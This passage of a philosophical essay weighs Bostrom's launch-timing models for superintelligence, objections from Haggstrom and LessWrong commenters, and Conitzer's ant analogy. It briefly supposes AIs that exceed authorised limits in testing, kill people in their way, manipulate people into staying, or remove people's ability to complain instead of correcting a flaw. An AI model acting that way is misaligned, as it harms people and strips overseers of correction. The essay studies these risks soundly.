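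Accepting correction is still a demanding requirement. Suppose internal tests show that a powerful new model, about to be released, doesn't reliably stay within its authorised limits. The developer could recognise this as a failure without a theory of the ideal future, and the people the model might harm would be alive now.

One of Carlsmith's hopes depends on whether new models can pass tests like this. He suggested that if more powerful AIs followed instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, they could safely do a great deal of useful work, including research on making their successors safe. A single failed test wouldn't refute him, since he never said this reliability would come automatically, and the developer in the example finds the problem before release. But that developer would still have failed to get reliable instruction-following, which is a much less demanding goal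 than exact values.

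## Whether an AI that spares and serves present humanity would be enough

Developers might build an AI that reliably follows instructions, or that treats people decently for some other reason, without its values ever being exact. Whether living people should be satisfied with such an AI depends on what it does for them. An AI spares present humanity if it leaves living people alive and secure. It serves them if it also makes their lives healthier, longer or better.

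An AI could spare present humanity without serving it. A machine that turned everything beyond the solar system into paperclips would leave us alive, but it need not cure any diseases. An AI could also serve most people without sparing everyone, for example by ending cancer and ageing for seven billion people and killing the other billion because they were in the way of its laboratories.

Sparing people is more basic than serving them, but by itself it does little for people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day. An AI that only left us alone would not reduce that number, and nearly everyone alive today would still be dead within a century.

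### Superintelligence as a risky operation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building a superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will probably die fairly soon without the operation. Bostrom thinks the comparison others have made to Russian roulette is misleading, because people who refuse to play are safe. Throughout the paper, he uses the present-lives standard, which he calls a "person-affecting perspective", and leaves future generations for later work.

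His first calculation assumes that the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With superintelligent medicine, people might indefinitely keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. It isn't infinite because people would still have accidents. If launching the AI has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, life expectancy after launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as x is below about 97%.

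The general rule also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let m0 be the share of people who die each year before the launch and m1 the share afterwards, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of a year of life before and after. If yearly mortality stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. People can therefore expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years without the AI, and (1 − x) × q1/m1 with it. Launching gives them more if

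x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

The table applies this rule to AIs that serve people more or less well.

| What the AI does if it doesn't kill everyone | Life expectancy | Quality of life compared with now | Launching helps if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extends life and improves it | 1,400 years | double | 98.6% |
| Extends life without improving it | 1,400 years | the same | 97.1% |
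| Extends life but makes it worse | 1,400 years | half | 94.3% |
| Improves life without extending it | 40 years | double | 50% |
| Cures some diseases but not ageing | 60 years | the same | 33.3% |
| Only spares us | 40 years | the same | 0% |

The last row means that no risk is worth taking for an AI that merely leaves us alone, since we can get the same result by not building it. Such an AI can be enough, however, if it also stops somebody else from launching a dangerous one. Suppose a rival's AI has a 50% chance of killing everybody. People can then expect 20 more years rather than 40, so an AI that stopped the rival and did nothing else would be worth launching if its own chance of killing everybody was below 50%.

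Halving the quality of everyone's life for 1,400 years lowers the tolerable risk by less than three percentage points because the rule only compares launching now with never launching. An AI that makes life half as good still offers the equivalent of 700 ordinary years, which is far more than 40. But people also lose another 700, which matters a great deal if they could have had a better AI by waiting. Suppose that waiting is sure to produce the better AI, and that nobody can repair the worse one after launch. With 2.5% of people dying each year, it would be worth waiting up to about 27 years, by which time half of them would be dead. If people could repair the worse AI after launch, they would have much less reason to wait.

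The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the limit falls to about 44%. If they don't discount, but the value of a life grows only with the square root of its length, it falls to about 83%. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately, although their expected number of remaining years would be the same either way. His later models include both discounting and this kind of caution. In those models, the best delay is somewhat longer, but in most cases still not very long.

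### How long living people can afford to wait

In Bostrom's model, a remaining life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die each year. A one-year delay leaves 97.5% to benefit, so their expected result must be about 2.6% better (1/0.975) to make up for the delay. For example, if the AI has an 80% chance of sparing everyone now, that chance must be just over 82% next year. By the cosmic standard, Bostrom was willing to wait more than ten million years to improve the odds by one percentage point.

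He then works out the best time to launch if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls at a continuous rate r. The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The next table gives some results.

| How much of the remaining risk each year's work removes | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
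|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | wait 8 months | wait 9.4 years | wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | wait 2.6 years | wait 3.9 years | wait 4.6 years |

Fast progress soon makes the risk small, which leaves little reason to wait longer. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves so little that launching a machine with a 50% chance of killing everyone may be the best choice under the model.

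The model seems to overstate the harm of short delays. About 60 million people die each year, which is about 0.8% of the population, not 2.5%. The higher figure gives the right life expectancy if mortality never changes, but people are much less likely to die when young, and about half the world is younger than 30 or so. At a rate of 0.8%, a year's delay has to improve the expected result by only about 0.8% to be worthwhile. Putting that rate into the formula changes the best delay from eight months to about eleven years when the risk is 20% and each year's work removes a tenth of it. The true best delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. But even people who care only about themselves and their contemporaries can be more cautious than the table suggests.

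Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after a sufficiently powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the machine itself. In many versions of his model, the best course is therefore to reach that point quickly, then pause for a few months or years before releasing the system widely. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire in practice, such as by moving the work to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban.

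A pause of that length might be enough to find out whether a machine follows instructions, but hardly enough to discover what humanity would want after centuries of reflection, unless the machine did most of the investigating. If finding exact values took fifty years, roughly half the people now alive would die first. Under the present-lives standard, that is a strong reason to accept rougher values if they are safe enough.

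But we can't use these models to determine how well the AI should serve people, because in all of them waiting reduces the chance that the AI kills everyone but has no effect on how good life is if people survive. A fuller model would also account for developers using the time to improve the AI's understanding of what people want, and for how much of that improvement could wait until after launch.

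### Objections to the 97% figure

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent in his paper. He accepts that requiring everybody on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that people want what they should want according to the calculation. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject even 1% as crazy.

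In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a surgical patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform it. This reasonably defends doing the calculation, but launching a superintelligence would be a single operation on eight billion patients, including those who had refused it.

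The calculation also averages over people whose interests differ. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch, and less to lose, than the young and comfortable. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier still. He says much less about whether the worst off would receive the benefits. Suppose the AI extends life to 1,400 years for only one person in ten and changes nothing for the rest. Average life expectancy is then 176 years, and the rule permits a 77% risk of killing everybody. But nine in ten people would gain nothing by accepting that risk, so their own limit is zero.

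One commenter on LessWrong pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of death can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 97% of people and giving the other 3% very long lives. Most of us would regard the second option as monstrous. The commenter adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have descendants.

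Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that, under its stated assumptions, launching increases life expectancy at risks of up to 97%, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that there may be reasons to distinguish killing people from allowing technology to progress, even when the numbers are the same. Some people also care about inequality, and the second deal produces extremely unequal outcomes. These are good reasons not to treat the deals as morally identical, and they also give us reason to doubt that we can judge what would be good enough by life expectancy alone.

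Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of preparing a "motte-and-bailey", advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He thinks readers will remember the case for speed, and that Bostrom can then say he was only exploring one perspective. A commenter predicted that other people would use *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* in this way, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible. But in the discussion of the paper, Bostrom said he would not argue that the present-lives standard is correct, or that it is "the one I would all-things-considered endorse". He thinks its implications are worth working out because it may be part of a more plausible view.

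### People who want humanity to continue

Quality-adjusted years measure how long and how well people live, but living people also care about what happens after they die. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy and for the world not to end.

This affects how we judge the AI that makes life so absorbing that people stop having children. The AI serves people well if their interests are only health, long life and enjoyment. But if their interests also include getting what they want, it harms everyone who wanted humanity to continue, even if they eventually stop caring. The present-lives standard can therefore protect future people through living people's wishes, much as CEV does.

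Bostrom considers people's concern for their relatives. A grandmother who would benefit from an early launch might prefer a later one for the sake of her grandchildren, who have time to wait. But her grandchildren might want an earlier launch so that she lives to see it. Bostrom thinks these effects roughly cancel out. This may be right about the best launch date, but it leaves out the wish for people to still exist in five hundred years. Bostrom accepts that many people have that wish, and says it belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk.

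Commenters disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to survive. One cited falling birth rates, how little politics deals with the distant future, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues. Participants in that survey did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way. Another commenter replied that almost any politician would be horrified by a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Both could be right, since people can sincerely want humanity to survive without being willing to give up much for it.

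We can add this wish to Bostrom's rule. Suppose that someone values humanity's survival as much as v extra years of their own life, and that humanity will survive if nobody launches the AI. Launching is then better for that person if (1 − x) × (1,400 + v) exceeds 40 + v.

| Value of humanity's survival, in years of one's own life | Highest tolerable risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
| 40 | 94% |
| 1,400 | 49% |
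| 10,000 | 12% |

Someone in the second row would be only just willing to give up all of an average remaining life to save humanity, yet under the rule they could still accept a 94% risk of extinction. The promised 1,400 years of life outweigh a concern for posterity that most people would consider heroic. Anyone who finds this absurd probably values a very long life less than the calculation assumes, or thinks a chance of personal benefit is the wrong kind of reason for risking everyone else.

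An AI that serves such people has to leave room for children and grandchildren, but it doesn't have to settle the galaxies unless enough living people care about that too. In practice, this may bring its task close to the long-run human standard, because each generation will presumably want the next ones to have good lives.

### A comfortable reserve

Suppose an AI takes most of the universe for itself and leaves us a pleasant reserve, perhaps the Earth or, as Bostrom once suggested, the whole Milky Way. Everyone there is healthy and well fed. Whether this would be enough depends a good deal on who runs the reserve.

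If people in the reserve govern themselves, the AI needs to know where the reserve's boundary is and which of its own actions would affect them, but it doesn't need a theory of the good life. However, it might do very badly at protecting them from one another. If a dictator seizes the reserve, an AI that never interferes will leave everybody else under the dictator's rule. An AI that does interfere has to distinguish a legitimate government from an illegitimate one, which people have been arguing about for thousands of years.

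If the AI itself governs the reserve, the result depends on how much people mind losing self-government. Someone who thinks this loss would make life half as good should put this AI in the third row of the first table, with a limit of 94%. Someone who thinks life under a benevolent machine would not be worth living should give it no credit. The AI could apply the rule with either judgment but couldn't use the rule to choose one. It might avoid choosing by offering a managed region and a self-governing one and letting people move between them, though it would still have to decide what to do about parents who wanted to raise children in the managed region.

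Bostrom's rule also assumes that life after the launch has some positive value. Several commenters objected that a superintelligence could leave people worse off than dead, for example if its owners used it to keep everybody else in permanent servitude. Suppose a successful launch gives people 1,400 years at the present quality of life, and a failed one gives them 1,400 years of misery. If each miserable year is as bad as an ordinary year is good, launching beats never launching only when the chance of failure is below about 49%. If each is ten times as bad, the limit falls to about 9%.

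Long life therefore makes some mistakes much more serious for living people, even if we don't count future generations. An AI that could keep us alive for centuries needs to be very reliable about not trapping us in lives we hate. The most useful safeguard may be a right to leave, including the right to refuse further treatment. The AI could respect that right without knowing exactly what makes a life good, provided it didn't manipulate people into staying.

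### Small errors in very long lives

Even a pleasant life could slowly get worse. Suppose an AI's model of boredom is slightly wrong, and everyone's quality of life falls by 1% every decade as a result. Someone with a life expectancy of 40 years loses about 4% of the value of their remaining life, and might never notice. Someone with a life expectancy of 1,400 years loses about 58%, because the error has much longer to accumulate. If the AI instead made every year 1% worse from the start, both people would lose 1%.

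The person with the long life is still far better off than without the AI, with the equivalent of about 580 good years rather than 40. But they have lost more than 800 years' worth of value to a flaw that would have been trivial in an ordinary lifetime. So the longer an AI extends people's lives, the more precisely it needs to understand novelty and meaning, unless somebody can correct it along the way. People would have centuries to notice such a flaw and complain, which should be enough if the AI listens, but not if it responds by removing their ability to feel bored.

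Some people doubt that they would want such long lives. Bostrom considers a "full cup" view, on which dying before about seventy is bad but living far beyond that age is not much better. On this view, most of the benefit of superintelligence would come from better lives rather than longer ones, and young people would risk losing their normal share of years for a much smaller gain. He accepts that the best launch date would then be significantly later.

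He rejects the view because old age now usually brings illness, loneliness and the loss of friends, and people may be confusing those problems with long life itself. He cites a study that asked hospital patients aged eighty or over how much of their next year they would trade for spending the rest of it in excellent health. Over two-thirds would part with a month at the very most. This shows that many old people value staying alive more than others assume, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone would enjoy their nine-hundredth year.

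In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom defends the possibility of a meaningful life after superintelligence, in a world where nobody needs to work. Haggstrom suspects that most readers' reaction to the book's scenarios will be closer to "yuck". If so, an AI that gave people Bostrom's idea of a splendid future could serve Bostrom much better than it served most other people. It would do better to let people try such lives and return to their old ones if they didn't like them.

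### Humans who serve ants

We may also lack the ideas needed to tell a superintelligence how to serve us. The computer scientist Conitzer explores this in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by imagining humans who are devoted to ants and really do want to help them. He asks whether any form of devotion would be satisfactory from the ants' point of view, and answers with seven short memoirs by these imagined humans.

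In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, because ants can recognise these tasks. They never study disease, so they are helpless when the colonies start to die. In the second, the humans have more freedom and get great satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed enormous numbers of anteaters and release them next to ant colonies. The ants couldn't have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of an anteater farm.

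The next three memoirs each describe a restriction that might prevent such a disaster, but in all three a fungus destroys many colonies. In the first, humans may study whatever they like in their spare time but go on helping the ants only in the old ways. In the second, they may give the ants information but not intervene, and they find that nobody can explain infectious disease to an ant. In the third, they may act on their own theories, but only in ways the ants could recognise, such as steering an infected ant away from its colony. They may not develop an antifungal drug, because no ant could understand it.

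These restrictions resemble proposals for making AI safe, including oracles and some kinds of corrigible AI. Conitzer argues that they might work as intended and still prevent the AI from giving us the help we need most. An AI allowed to do only things we understand could be safe enough to spare us but of little use against ageing.

The sixth memoir is the closest analogy to an AI that spares and serves us. Humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it. They keep the ants on Earth, prevent new diseases, start work on the threats from meteorites and volcanoes, and plan to move the planet when the Sun becomes dangerous. Laboratories of human scientists spread across the galaxy, all working to keep the ants safe, though the ants don't know what a planet is. Conitzer says some people might find this acceptable, but wonders whether the ants would have liked to visit other planets, even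 if that meant slightly different ant hills.

This arrangement looks very good for the ants by the present-lives standard, since they are safe and can live as ants like. They miss opportunities they could never have imagined. Someone who judges by the cosmic standard should worry much more, because an entire galaxy is devoted to keeping one species exactly as it is.

In the seventh memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do. It decides that some ants would like to travel close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question even has a meaning, because a creature that understood relativity would no longer be much like an ant. The same doubt applies to CEV if the extrapolated people differ enough from the originals.

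The comparison with ants may exaggerate our difficulty. Unlike ants, which have no idea of infectious disease, we know what ageing is and can ask for a cure. We can also recognise that a drug is reducing deaths without understanding how it works, as patients do all the time. Conitzer admits that his argument is weaker if a superintelligence is only somewhat cleverer than us and people could follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He doubts this is likely, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of what humans can comprehend.

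For most of what living people urgently want, being able to recognise the results is probably enough. We can tell whether we are healthy and whether we are free to refuse an offer. Options we have never imagined are harder to judge, but living people can bear missing some of those more easily than dying early.

### How much the word "serve" contains

An AI that serves people needs some idea of what is good for them, so part of the value-loading problem remains, and how much remains depends on what service the AI provides.

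| What people ask of the AI | What it has to get right |
|---|---|
| Leave us alone | who counts as a person, and which of its actions would harm people |
| Cure the diseases we name | also what a healthy body is, and when a patient has really agreed |
| Keep us alive for centuries | also which changes to memory and character a person would accept |
| Make our lives better | also what makes a life go well, and what to do when people disagree |
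| Run the world for us | nearly everything people care about |

The first three tasks need far less than a complete account of human values, but they can still go badly wrong. An AI that misunderstood the third might keep people's bodies young while replacing their personalities, and those people could truthfully say they felt wonderful. The fourth is much more demanding if the AI decides for people what a better life is. It is easier if the AI offers help and lets people refuse it, because they can then act on their own values without first explaining them. The AI must still avoid manipulating them, and someone must decide what happens when one person's choice harms another.

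Living people could also ask for these services one after another. Bostrom notes that effective anti-ageing treatments might come from a specialised AI, or from ordinary medicine, before anyone releases a full superintelligence. He thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years for a safer superintelligence if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years. The risk of dying during those fifty years would then be lower than the present risk of dying within ten.

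If yearly mortality fell to 0.07% for everyone, about 5.7 million people would die each year. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would then justify a delay of up to about 14 years, rather than 16 months. People now alive could be much more particular about the values of any more powerful machine, and they would have more reason to be, because they could expect to live more than a thousand more years.
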